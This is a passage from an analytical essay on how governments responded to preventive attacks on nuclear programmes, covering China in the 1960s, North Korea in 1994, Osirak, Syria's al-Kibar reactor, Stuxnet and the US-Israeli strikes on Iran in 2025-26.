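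Officials below them kept arguing. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff described a 17 September meeting of planners in a memo published alongside McCone's. Henry Rowen of the Pentagon said his colleagues were thinking too much about the next few years and too little about the next fifteen. He expected the Soviets to approve of an attack privately and perhaps protest publicly. He said other countries would be frightened at first but might soon feel relieved. Komer and Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of planning, worried that the precedent might encourage Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to attack Israel's nuclear facilities, and that the Soviets might try something similar.

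Bundy put the question to Dobrynin on 25 September. Dobrynin did not answer directly but made clear that Moscow already took a Chinese bomb for granted. He said it was unimportant against the Soviet Union or the United States and would have only a psychological effect in Asia. He blamed the split with Beijing on Mao's megalomania but gently mentioned that the Soviet treaty with China still existed. This does not sound like the private approval Rowen expected, although an ambassador might not have revealed such approval over lunch.

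The dates suggest that the Soviet response played a somewhat smaller role than Burr and Richelson give it. They write that it effectively settled the argument over direct action, but the president had ruled out an unprovoked attack by the United States alone ten days before Dobrynin replied. Dobrynin's answer closed off a joint attack. Khrushchev's refusal in 1963 had more influence on the earlier decision, because Robert Johnson's study treated Soviet consent as very unlikely. President Johnson also held back because he was campaigning as the candidate of peace, he wanted to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China, and his intelligence agencies could not be sure they had found all the plants.

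China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. Most of the world reacted calmly, and some Asians were proud of the test, but President Chiang Kai-shek of Taiwan was shocked. He told the American ambassador that Asia would never be the same, and later demanded military action against the nuclear sites. Washington gave him its usual assurances of protection. Unlike either of today's leading AI powers, China was then poor and outside the United Nations. Even so, American officials thought an unprovoked attack on it would do the United States too much diplomatic harm.

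### Moscow sounds out Washington, 1969

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over Zhenbao, an island in a border river. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb. *Sino Soviet border conflict*, a report by the American defence research organisation CNA, describes the Soviet policy that followed as coercive diplomacy. Moscow repeatedly offered talks about the border while hinting that it might attack China's nuclear sites, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

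In August, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer under diplomatic cover, asked William Stearman, a Vietnam specialist at the State Department, how the United States would react to such an attack. The National Security Archive has published Stearman's record of the conversation. An account quoted by National Review leaves open whether Davydov meant to intimidate the Chinese, to test American reactions to a real plan, or both. Whatever his purpose, a conversation between officials of their rank committed neither government to anything.

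Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, later recalled that Nixon had told a meeting a few days earlier that it would be against American interests to let China be "smashed" in a war with the Soviet Union. The United States did not then recognise the government in Beijing, but Nixon wanted a new approach to China and saw its value as a counterweight to Moscow. Some State Department specialists on the Soviet Union had made a similar argument in 1963. They said a small Chinese arsenal might help to deter Moscow without threatening the United States, so Washington should not help to destroy it.

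The administration responded mostly in public and in mild language. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out other communists about a strike. In early September Elliot Richardson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, said that the United States would not take sides but would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major breach of the peace. The private reasoning was more direct and favoured China's survival. In a memo to Nixon later that month, Kissinger advised making it clear that Washington was not playing along, because American reactions might affect what Moscow decided.

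History News Network's *USSR planned nuclear attack on China in 1969, claims Chinese historian* reports Liu Chenshan's claim that Washington told Moscow a nuclear attack would start a third world war. National Review treated Davydov's question as some support for Liu, but the question shows only that a Soviet officer asked about an attack, and Richardson's careful wording is hard to reconcile with an ultimatum. Burr and Richelson cite the journalist Patrick Tyler's opposite argument, that Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet attack.

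Nobody has shown that the American response stopped an attack, or that Moscow intended one. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks began in October. If Moscow made its threats to get China to negotiate, they worked. Helms may have helped Moscow, since his remarks gave Beijing another reason to take the threats seriously.

### Why a shared fear was not enough

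Khrushchev and Nixon both had good reasons to dislike a nuclear China, but a rival in that position can still do better by staying out of an attack. An attacker wants a partner largely to share the blame, which the partner most wants to avoid. If American bombs had destroyed the Chinese plants in 1964, the Soviet Union would have gained the same delay in China's program whether or not it had helped. By staying out, it could also have condemned the attack and kept its standing among communists.

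The United States and the Soviet Union also feared China at different times. In 1963 Kennedy saw it as the main American opponent of the future, while Khrushchev still hoped to repair relations. By 1969 Chinese and Soviet soldiers were killing each other, and Nixon could see some advantage in a China that worried Moscow. Each government was therefore asked to help remove a danger that was more urgent for its rival, which would have made that rival safer.

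Sounding out another government about an attack was itself risky, because it gave that government a damaging secret. Khrushchev apparently feared that the American approaches to him would become public. In 1969 Helms revealed Moscow's soundings to the press, where Beijing could read about them.

### South Korea and the Yongbyon reactor, 1994

In 1994 the main obstacle to an American attack on North Korea was the danger to its ally South Korea. North Korea could extract plutonium for bombs from the used fuel of its reactor at Yongbyon. In May it began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods and did not let international inspectors preserve the evidence that would show how much plutonium it had already made. American officials thought the unloaded rods held enough for about five or six bombs.

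William Perry, the US secretary of defense, had the Pentagon prepare an attack on Yongbyon with precision-guided weapons. He and Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary, wrote in 2002 that they had been highly confident of destroying the site without spreading radioactivity. They also expected a war would probably follow. Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, and in March a North Korean negotiator had threatened to turn it into a sea of fire. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, military leaders told President Clinton in May that the first 90 days of a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops, not counting civilians.

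By Perry's account, he kept the strike in reserve and recommended sanctions instead. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, so he also proposed reinforcing the roughly 37,000 American troops in South Korea. Clinton and his advisers were discussing those reinforcements on 16 June when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. He told them that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, was willing to freeze the nuclear programme. In October the United States and North Korea signed an agreement to exchange the freeze for fuel oil and two civilian reactors.

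Years later, Kim Young-sam, South Korea's president at the time, claimed a larger part in preventing an attack. He said he had learned that the American embassy was preparing to evacuate civilians, concluded that an attack was close, and told Clinton by telephone that he would not commit a single South Korean soldier to the war. He had reason to want the credit when he told this story. Other accounts confirm that the strike plan existed and that American officials in Seoul discussed an evacuation in June. They do not show that he stopped an attack Clinton had chosen, because Clinton was still deciding about sanctions and reinforcements.

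Kim often sounded tougher than Washington in public. He supported sanctions, and in October he complained to the *New York Times* that the Americans were too eager to compromise. If his story about the call is true, he wanted more pressure on the North but privately refused to support a war it might cause.

Japan was also at risk, because North Korea had tested a missile in 1993 that could reach parts of the country and American forces would have used Japanese bases in a war. US planners asked the Japanese government what support it could provide, such as ports, airfields and supplies, and it had no clear answer. The constitution restricted the use of force, no law covered most of the requests, and from April Japan had a minority government. Japanese leaders said they would go along with UN sanctions but were slow to commit to stopping the money that Koreans in Japan sent to the North. Their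 legal difficulties are much better documented than anything they told Washington privately about a strike. In 1997 Japan and the United States revised their defence guidelines, partly because of these legal problems.

South Korea's exposure to retaliation restrained Washington whether or not Kim made the call. An attacker that values an ally has to weigh the deaths the ally would suffer, and it may need the ally's army and ports for the war that follows. The United States could have bombed Yongbyon with aircraft and missiles based outside South Korea, but North Korea could still have shelled Seoul.

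Allies exposed to retaliation are not always cautious. Taiwan risked Chinese retaliation in 1963 and still asked for a raid, because it expected a Chinese bomb to ruin its plans for the mainland. South Korea, by contrast, was already within range of the North's guns and stood to lose far more from a war than it could gain from the destruction of one reactor. An ally can object only if it learns of the plan in time. South Korea's President Kim said he learned of the danger from plans to evacuate Americans, not from a request by Washington for his consent.

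## Open and secret attacks: Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Stuxnet

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, without giving other governments a chance to object. Israel then announced the raid and defended it. In September 2007 it destroyed a reactor in Syria, but did not admit this for more than ten years. Stuxnet, a computer program that security researchers discovered in 2010, had been damaging Iran's uranium-enrichment machines, and no government has officially admitted making it. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid but never condemned the other two attacks, and few governments commented on them.

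Whether an attack was open or secret can't explain the whole contrast in how other states responded, because the targets' conduct also differed. Iraq had let international inspectors into its reactor, while Syria had hidden its reactor and Iran was enriching uranium in defiance of the Security Council.

### Osirak and Resolution 487

Israel explained the attack within two days. The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) said that reliable sources had shown the reactor was designed to produce atomic bombs, and that Israel would be their target.

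This openness made the raid easier to criticise. At the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), Uganda's delegate said that the facts were not in dispute because Israel admitted them. Israel had also claimed a right to do the same again, which Ireland's delegate called "deeply worrying". Governments were therefore debating whether such strikes should be allowed in future, as well as the raid itself.

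On 19 June all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. It strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel not to repeat it. It called the raid a serious threat to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspections that check whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. It recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, said Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress", and asked Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. But it imposed no sanctions and set no sum or deadline for the redress.

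The US government had decided on that limit well before the vote. On 10 June the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told Israel's ambassador, Ephraim Evron, that the United States would veto any sanctions but would support a condemnation worded like its own. Evron reported this the same day in a secret cable, the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Telegram from Washington embassy to Foreign Office* (1981). On 12 June President Reagan approved the strategy described in Stoessel's *U.S. Strategy for UN Security Council Meeting on the Israeli Raid* (1981), which was to condemn Israel harshly without punishing it.

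Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN, carried out this strategy in a single speech. She told the Council that the raid had shocked her government but that nothing had weakened America's commitment to Israel. After the vote she interpreted the resolution narrowly, saying that in the American view Israel had violated the Charter solely because it had not exhausted peaceful means. On that reading, a similar attack might be lawful once diplomacy had failed. Uganda's delegate had voted for the same text because he thought it rejected any right to attack a country over what it might do later. The vote was unanimous even though Council members disagreed about whether preventive attacks could ever be legal.

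The Soviet delegate called the lack of sanctions a serious flaw. Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoun Hammadi, blamed it on the American veto, but Iraq still accepted the text.

In November the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, went further. It called the raid an act of aggression, a term that Resolution 487 does not use, and asked all states to stop sending arms to Israel. The UN General Assembly (1981) also demanded that Israel pay compensation, but it could not enforce any of this. The resolution passed by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *UN Assembly Condemns Israel*. Israel and the United States voted against it, and every member of the European Economic Community except Greece abstained. The Assembly kept returning to the subject, but support fell. By 1986 the vote was 86 in favour and 5 against, with 55 abstentions, according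 to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Armed Israeli aggression against the Iraqi nuclear installations* (1986).

### The delayed aircraft

The United States did impose one material penalty on Israel, suspending the delivery of four F-16s on 10 June while it reviewed the raid. Other arms continued to arrive on schedule, according to JTA's *Reagan Administration Still Undecided on Lifting F-16s Ban* (1981). Israel had bombed Osirak with American F-16s, which it had agreed to use only in self-defence. In *Israeli Strike*, a White House legal memo, Kimmitt (1981) explained that a country that substantially violated such an agreement would lose American military sales, credits and deliveries.

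Richard Allen, the national security adviser, told Reagan in *Political Strategy for Responding to Israeli Attack* (Allen, 1981) that the administration did not have to determine whether Israel had broken the law and could treat the raid as a political matter.

In July Israeli aircraft bombed Palestinian positions in Beirut, and Lebanese officials said 300 civilians had died. Reagan then extended the suspension indefinitely. According to JTA's *Haig Decision on F-16s Based on Objective Reality*, Haig said deliveries could resume if Lebanon became calmer. Reagan lifted the suspension in August, and by then it covered 14 F-16s and two F-15s. JTA's *Israeli Envoy Denies Deal Was Made to Lift Embargo on Planes* reported that the administration had not determined whether Israel had violated the agreement and had not asked Israel to promise to behave differently in future. The first four jets reached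 Israel in early September.

The bombing of Osirak therefore delayed four aircraft by less than three months. It may have helped delay the other twelve, but by then Washington was at least as concerned about Lebanon.

### What officials said in private

Haig was far more sympathetic to Israel in private than his government was in public. When Evron protested about the suspension, Haig said he agreed with everything the ambassador had told him, and that the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had wanted to stop all military aid. The administration denied that its senior officials had disagreed, and Weinberger denied recommending this, according to JTA's *White House Denies Security Advisors Differed over Penalty for Israel*. Haig had an obvious motive to present himself to the Israelis as their defender, but there is independent evidence that Weinberger was angry. A British official overheard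 him say that Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, must have lost control of his senses, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel's raid on Osirak*.

Reagan's private view was somewhere between theirs. In his *Diary Entry* for 9 June, Reagan (1981) wrote that he could understand Begin's fear but thought Begin had chosen the wrong option. He also wrote that the United States was not turning on Israel, because that would invite the Arabs to attack. Two days later he told Evron that he was not reconsidering relations with Israel, according to the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Telegram from Washington Embassy to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 'Evron-the President'* (1981). So the public condemnation of the raid was sincere, but Reagan did not want to punish Israel for it.

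He also complained that Israel should have asked for American help in persuading France to stop supplying the reactor. But the previous administration had already raised the matter with France and Italy, and its ambassador in Israel had warned that an attack was likely. In the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021), Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz write that the new administration softened its response once officials realised they should have seen the raid coming.

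Egypt had more at stake than most Arab states. It had made peace with Israel in 1979, and Israel was due to return the last part of the Sinai in April 1982. President Anwar Sadat condemned the raid but continued with the peace process. His condemnation was more than a gesture towards Arab opinion, because he also pressed for a penalty in private. Haig told Evron that a severe message from Sadat had influenced the decision on the jets, and an Egyptian diplomat in Baghdad said that Sadat had insisted on the suspension, according to Indian Embassy Baghdad (1981). The diplomat also worried that Egypt's own nuclear installations would be at risk if Israel went unpunished.

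Evron told Reagan that many Arab states had not shed a tear over Iraq's loss. He may have been right, since Iraq had many enemies, but he was asking for the jets back at the time and had a reason to play down Arab anger. CIA analysts (1981) noted that Arab leaders far from Israel had learned that Israeli aircraft could reach their own military and economic facilities. That could alarm even a ruler who was pleased that Iraq had lost its reactor.

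### The inspectors and the French

Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that his inspectors had in January accounted for all of Iraq's nuclear material. He concluded that Israel had attacked the safeguards system as well as the reactor. Israel's delegate replied that inspectors came only a few times a year, gave notice, and could examine only what a country had declared. Other states' views of the raid depended heavily on whether they believed Eklund or Israel.

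On 12 June 1981, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency condemned Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor, with the United States voting against. In September the agency's annual conference suspended technical assistance to Israel. A year later the conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the American delegates walked out. The attempt to punish Israel left the agency without full US cooperation for about five months, until February 1983, after it had clarified Israel's status.

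France had sold Iraq the reactor and fuel, and a French engineer died in the raid. Iraq was also one of France's main oil suppliers and a large buyer of its weapons. In the Security Council, the French delegate defended the sale, saying that France exported nuclear technology only under international safeguards and that Iraq had accepted them all. He added that force would not make Israel safer. France voted for Resolution 487. In November it abstained, with most of its European partners, when the General Assembly called for an arms embargo.

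France trusted Iraq less than its public statements suggested. Declassified American documents show that French officials had told Washington about secret technical measures to make the reactor and its fuel harder to use for weapons. One was to irradiate the fuel in advance, which makes it dangerous to handle. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that the documents strongly suggest that the Europeans had already contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), a repost of the National Security Archive's introduction to the documents, points out that it isn't clear whether Israel knew about the measures. France could hardly have mentioned them in the Council without revealing its distrust to Iraq.

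France's relationship with Iraq survived the bombing. Iraq wanted to rebuild the reactor, but its war with Iran kept European engineers away and used up its money. France kept arming Iraq during that war, and in 1983 it lent Iraq five Super Étendard strike aircraft.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraq's nuclear programme using new Iraqi sources, found that the raid led Iraq's leaders to start a secret weapons programme but also forced them onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was badly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

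Some Americans came to judge the raid more kindly over the same period. Bill Clinton said years later that it had been, in retrospect, "a really good thing", according to USC Dornsife. By then Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and inspectors had uncovered the secret programme. Both seemed to vindicate the raid, but if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the secret programme was a result of it.

### Syria, 2007

Israel's policy of using force if necessary to keep nuclear weapons out of its enemies' hands is called the "Begin doctrine". *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022) traces it to the 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In 2007 Ehud Olmert, one of Begin's successors as prime minister, hoped that the United States would attack Syria's reactor for him.

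That spring Israeli officials showed the White House photographs of a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. It looked like a copy of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush writes in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that the CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because analysts had not found the other facilities that a programme would need. Bush had gone to war four years earlier over Iraqi weapons that were never found, and he told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it was a weapons programme.

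Bush offered to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, keeping force in reserve. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted an American strike but later wrote that nobody else in the meeting had agreed with him. Olmert rejected the diplomatic plan, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September. According to Elliott Abrams, then one of Bush's Middle East advisers, Bush admired Olmert's decision and ordered his staff to say nothing.

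Israel kept quiet because it thought President Bashar al-Assad would be less likely to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public. Its military censor stopped Israeli newspapers from reporting the attack except by quoting foreign ones. Syria could not accuse Israel of bombing a reactor without admitting that it had secretly built one, so it complained to the UN about Israeli aircraft in its airspace, and Assad told the BBC that they had hit an unused military building. Syrian workers cleared the wreckage and put up another building on the site.

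Very few governments said anything, and Arab governments were nearly silent. North Korea condemned Israel, although its part in building the reactor was not yet public. Turkey demanded an explanation after finding Israeli fuel tanks on its territory, and Olmert apologised for any violation of its airspace. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, complained in October about countries that bombed first and asked questions later, and said nobody had given his agency any evidence of a reactor.

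The United States published its evidence on 24 April 2008, in briefings that included photographs from inside the building. It said North Korea had helped build the reactor and that Syria had not intended it for peaceful purposes. ElBaradei criticised Washington for withholding the information and Israel for using force before inspectors could check it. But most of the attention turned to Syria, which let inspectors visit the site once, in June. They found particles of processed uranium, and Syria then refused the further access they asked for.

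In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building Israel had bombed in Syria in 2007 was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month its board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action. In 1981, by contrast, the board had condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's reactor.

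The American disclosure offers a rough way to separate the effect of openness from other causes. After April 2008 it was public knowledge that Israel had attacked and what it had probably hit, yet governments did not condemn the raid as they had condemned the 1981 attack. Few responded when Israel finally admitted the raid in March 2018. If publicity alone had caused the outcry over Osirak, there should have been another in 2008 or 2018. But by then months or years had passed without a war, and the evidence suggested that Syria had broken its own obligations. Secrecy mattered because it created that delay. In September 2007 few governments could have been sure what Israel had destroyed, and neither side was asking them to take a position.

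### Stuxnet

Stuxnet infected the industrial control systems at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It made centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, run in ways that damaged them while operators saw normal readings. A Belarusian security company found the program in June 2010, after it had spread well beyond its target. By September, the American security firm Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Most were unharmed because the program did damage only where it detected specific equipment. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

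In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that enemies had used software to cause problems for a limited number of centrifuges. Iran did not bring a case to the Security Council. Doing so would have been awkward, since the Council had ordered Iran in 2006 to stop enriching uranium.

The public learned from journalists who was probably responsible for Stuxnet. In January 2011 the *New York Times* reported signs of a joint American and Israeli operation. In June 2012 its reporter David Sanger gave a detailed account, based on interviews with unnamed officials, of a campaign that began under President Bush and that President Obama accelerated. Neither government officially confirmed it. But the US Justice Department investigated the leak, and in 2016 James Cartwright, a retired general, pleaded guilty to lying to investigators about his contacts with reporters. The government would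 have had little reason to pursue the leak so hard if the story had been invented.

Even then, few foreign ministries commented. The most prominent complaint had come earlier, in January 2011, when Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's ambassador to NATO, said that Stuxnet could have caused another Chernobyl and that NATO should investigate. Russia had its own people and reputation to protect, because its engineers were then preparing Iran's civilian reactor at Bushehr, where Stuxnet had infected staff computers.

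Lawyers were more willing than governments to classify Stuxnet under international law. About twenty experts invited by a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia wrote the *Tallinn Manual* (2013). They agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, which the UN Charter generally forbids. Some also thought it was serious enough to count as an armed attack, which would have allowed Iran to respond with force unless the attackers could claim that they had acted in self-defence. The experts did not speak for NATO or their governments.

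In September 2012 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said that cyber operations causing significant destruction would probably count as a use of force, but he did not mention Stuxnet.

### Banks and an oil company

Iran never announced a reprisal for Stuxnet, but two later cyber campaigns looked like retaliation. From late 2011 to mid-2013, attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. US prosecutors later counted 46 financial institutions hit over a total of 176 days. Hundreds of thousands of customers were at times unable to reach their accounts online, and the banks spent tens of millions of dollars defending against the attacks. In August 2012 another attack wiped data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, though oil production continued.

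The evidence against Iran is stronger for the attacks on the banks. In 2016 the Justice Department charged seven Iranians who had worked for companies employed by the Iranian government, including its Revolutionary Guards. None has stood trial, so no court has tested the case. According to a leaked 2013 National Security Agency memo, intercepted communications showed that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western actions against Iran's nuclear sector.

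The public case that Iran attacked Aramco rests mainly on statements by American officials, many of them unnamed, and on technical clues. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility. The motive is also less clear, though the leaked memo links the attack to the wiping of computers in Iran's own oil industry in April 2012.

If Iran was behind both campaigns, its retaliation for the sabotage harmed many who had no part in it, including the banks' customers. Saudi Arabia was hostile to Iran's nuclear programme, but nobody has shown that it helped with Stuxnet.

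### Whether silence meant approval

The lack of protest over Syria and Stuxnet is weak evidence that other states accepted those attacks as lawful. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, concluded that a failure to react can be evidence that states accept a practice as lawful, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Most governments were not in a position to react in September 2007, because they did not know what Israel had bombed. It is doubtful that the circumstances called for a reaction to Stuxnet, since no government had admitted the operation and Iran was not asking others to judge it.

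Some of the silence did come from approval, including Bush's if Abrams's account is accurate. American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks in 2010 show that several Arab leaders privately wanted the United States to deal with Iran's nuclear programme, and one Saudi diplomat recalled King Abdullah urging the Americans to cut off the head of the snake. In January 2010, months before anyone discovered Stuxnet, Volker Perthes, the head of a research institute that advises the German government, told American diplomats that covert sabotage would work better than a military strike. These people wanted Iran's programme slowed, but the cables contain little about whether they accepted that any state may sabotage a rival.

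Governments can also stay silent out of fear. By 2007, Arab governments had seen Israeli aircraft reach Baghdad, and many relied on American protection. Protesting on behalf of Syria, which several of them distrusted, would have offended Washington. It could also have drawn them into a quarrel that Syria seemed anxious to avoid.

Doubt about the facts was strongest at the start, and it became a less convincing explanation for governments' silence after the American briefing of 2008 and Sanger's account of 2012. But by then the attacks were no longer new, and a government that had said nothing at the time would have had to explain why it was only now objecting.

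Governments with cyber forces of their own had a reason to avoid taking a legal position on Stuxnet. If they had called it an illegal use of force, others could have quoted them after their next operation. If they had called it lawful, they would have invited similar attacks on themselves. Israeli legal scholars Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined eleven later cyber operations in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) and found that governments tended to keep their legal position vague even when they were the victims. A wish to keep their options open explains this better than approval of the attacks does.

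A government's silence about who was behind an attack does not necessarily mean that it approves of the attack. After the attack on Aramco, Saudi Arabia's own oil company, the Saudi interior ministry said in December 2012 that the attackers had worked from several foreign countries, but it did not name Iran.

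## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, while Iran and the United States were negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme. Nine days later American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and, on 23 June, at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. A ceasefire took hold the next day.

The second attack was far larger. On 28 February 2026, two days after another round of talks, the United States and Israel struck targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and against Arab states that host American forces. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum to end the war in June, but the truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships.

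The war was still going on in late November. Iran was keeping the strait closed, its Houthi allies in Yemen were firing missiles at the Saudi capital, and the Pentagon put the cost to the United States at more than $48.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *US/Israel-Iran war* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said he still hoped for a negotiated end, but President Trump said the Iranians wanted a deal he could not accept, according to The Korea Times' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026).

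The attackers immediately acknowledged both attacks, so no government could claim ignorance, as many could over Syria in 2007. Israel's defence ministry called the 2026 attack "preemptive", and Trump spoke of imminent threats. The evidence of an imminent threat was thin. *Push from Saudis, Israel helped move Trump to attack Iran* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from the Washington Post) notes that the IAEA had seen no sign that Iran had resumed enriching uranium after the 2025 strikes. A US intelligence agency had estimated that Iran would need a decade to build a missile that could reach the United States, if it decided to build one. Other governments were therefore judging a preventive attack whose justification many experts disputed from the first day.

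### What governments said

Most governments avoided taking a side in 2026. Rebecca Hamilton's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (Just Security, 2026), written on the day of the attack, quotes several of the first statements. *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026), by the Israeli legal scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, collects more of them. *Israel and US attacks against Iran (2025)* sets out the legal positions of states and international organisations on the 2025 attacks.

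| Third party | June 2025 | From 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Took no part; said the US had acted to "alleviate" the Iranian threat | Said it took no part in the strikes; did not call them unlawful |
| France | Shared the aim but saw no legal basis for the American strikes | Criticised the legality; blamed Iran for the escalation |
| Germany | Chancellor Merz said Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone | Merz said it was no time to "lecture" allies |
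| G7 | Affirmed Israel's right to defend itself; called for de-escalation | Members ranged from Canada's support to Italy's rejection of the attack's legality |
| NATO's secretary general | Denied that the American strikes broke international law | Supported the attack |
| Gulf states | Condemned Israel's attack, then Iran's missiles at Al Udeid | Condemned Iran's retaliation; Saudi Arabia and the UAE called themselves bystanders |
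| Turkey | Condemned Israel's attack | Pressed the US and Iran to de-escalate |
| Japan | Condemned Israel's attack; gave no legal verdict on the American one | Gave no legal verdict; supported the attackers' political aims |
| Russia and China | Condemned both attackers | Condemned both attackers |
| IAEA | Found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June; its head said nobody should ever attack nuclear sites | Had reported no evidence of an active bomb programme |
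| UN Security Council | Divided; passed no resolution on the attacks | Condemned Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbours |

Japan reacted very differently to the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. On 13 June its foreign minister strongly condemned Israel for using force while diplomacy was under way. When the United States bombed Iran nine days later, Japan declined to say whether the strikes were legal and said it understood American determination to prevent an Iranian bomb. Saudi Arabia was also milder about the American strikes, expressing concern and only referring back to its earlier condemnation of the Israeli attack.

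Israel had killed scientists and hit residential buildings, while the United States bombed only nuclear sites in a war that had already started. But Japan and Saudi Arabia rely on the United States for protection and not on Israel, so the choice of targets is unlikely to explain all of the change in their responses.

In 2026 the attackers' legal case seems to have made little difference to their allies. According to Shany and Cohen in Just Security, the American ambassador told the Security Council that Iran had in effect been attacking the United States for 47 years. Trump said that Iran had been about to strike first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then have hit American troops, but he later backed away from this claim. Canada and Australia endorsed the operation within hours, in almost identical words, before anybody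 could have examined these claims.

Shany and Cohen think many Western governments treated the attack as illegal but legitimate. Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026 and had threatened to strike its neighbours if anyone attacked it, so few wanted to defend it. Belgium's foreign minister admitted the operation did not comply with international norms but called it "justified for global security". Shany and Cohen also think these reactions suggest that policymakers are losing faith in the law on the use of force. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to them, calls the attack a war of aggression and a clear violation of the UN Charter.

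Hamilton puts more weight on fear. She points out that Trump had threatened tariffs and worse against governments that opposed him, and that the European Union still needed American help against Russia. The same week, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia had voted for a UN resolution supporting Ukraine against a Russian violation of the same rule.

Both explanations are probably right, and Merz's own statement contains elements of each. He said that years of appeals and sanctions had achieved little, that Germany shared many of its partners' aims, and that it could not achieve them itself. The two explanations would, however, apply very differently to another target. A powerful attacker can expect states that depend on it to be careful in almost any conflict, but it can expect this much sympathy only when the target is as isolated as Iran.

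Spain was the first EU country to speak strongly against the 2026 attack, and Trump threatened to sanction Spain. The EU declared its solidarity with Spain. Shany and Cohen think the EU was responding to the threat rather than endorsing Spain's view of the law.

Outside the West, governments were more critical in both years. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement said that its 120 members "categorically condemn" Israel's attack, according to *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars on Völkerrechtsblog. Joint statements like this exaggerate the agreement behind them. India belongs to the movement, yet in June 2025 it distanced itself from a similar condemnation by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional bloc that includes China, Russia and Iran. India's own statement only expressed concern and urged both sides to avoid escalation. India buys weapons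 from Israel and had investments in an Iranian port. In 2026 the African Union condemned both the attack on Iran and Iran's response.

Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) records that several members of the Security Council condemned Israel's attack at the emergency session of 13 June 2025. The United States could veto any resolution condemning its own attacks. On 11 March 2026 the Council passed Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's "egregious attacks" on the Gulf states and Jordan, by 13 votes to none with two abstentions. It thus condemned the state under attack, whereas in 1981 it had unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq, unlike Iran, had not responded by firing missiles at half a dozen of its neighbours.

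The 2025 attacks also left the IAEA knowing less about the programme. Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites but let them into the undamaged ones. It wanted new rules for inspecting facilities that had come under military attack, and wanted the agency to condemn the attacks. Third parties that rely on the inspectors therefore had less information for judging the attackers' new claims about Iran eight months later.

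### What they did

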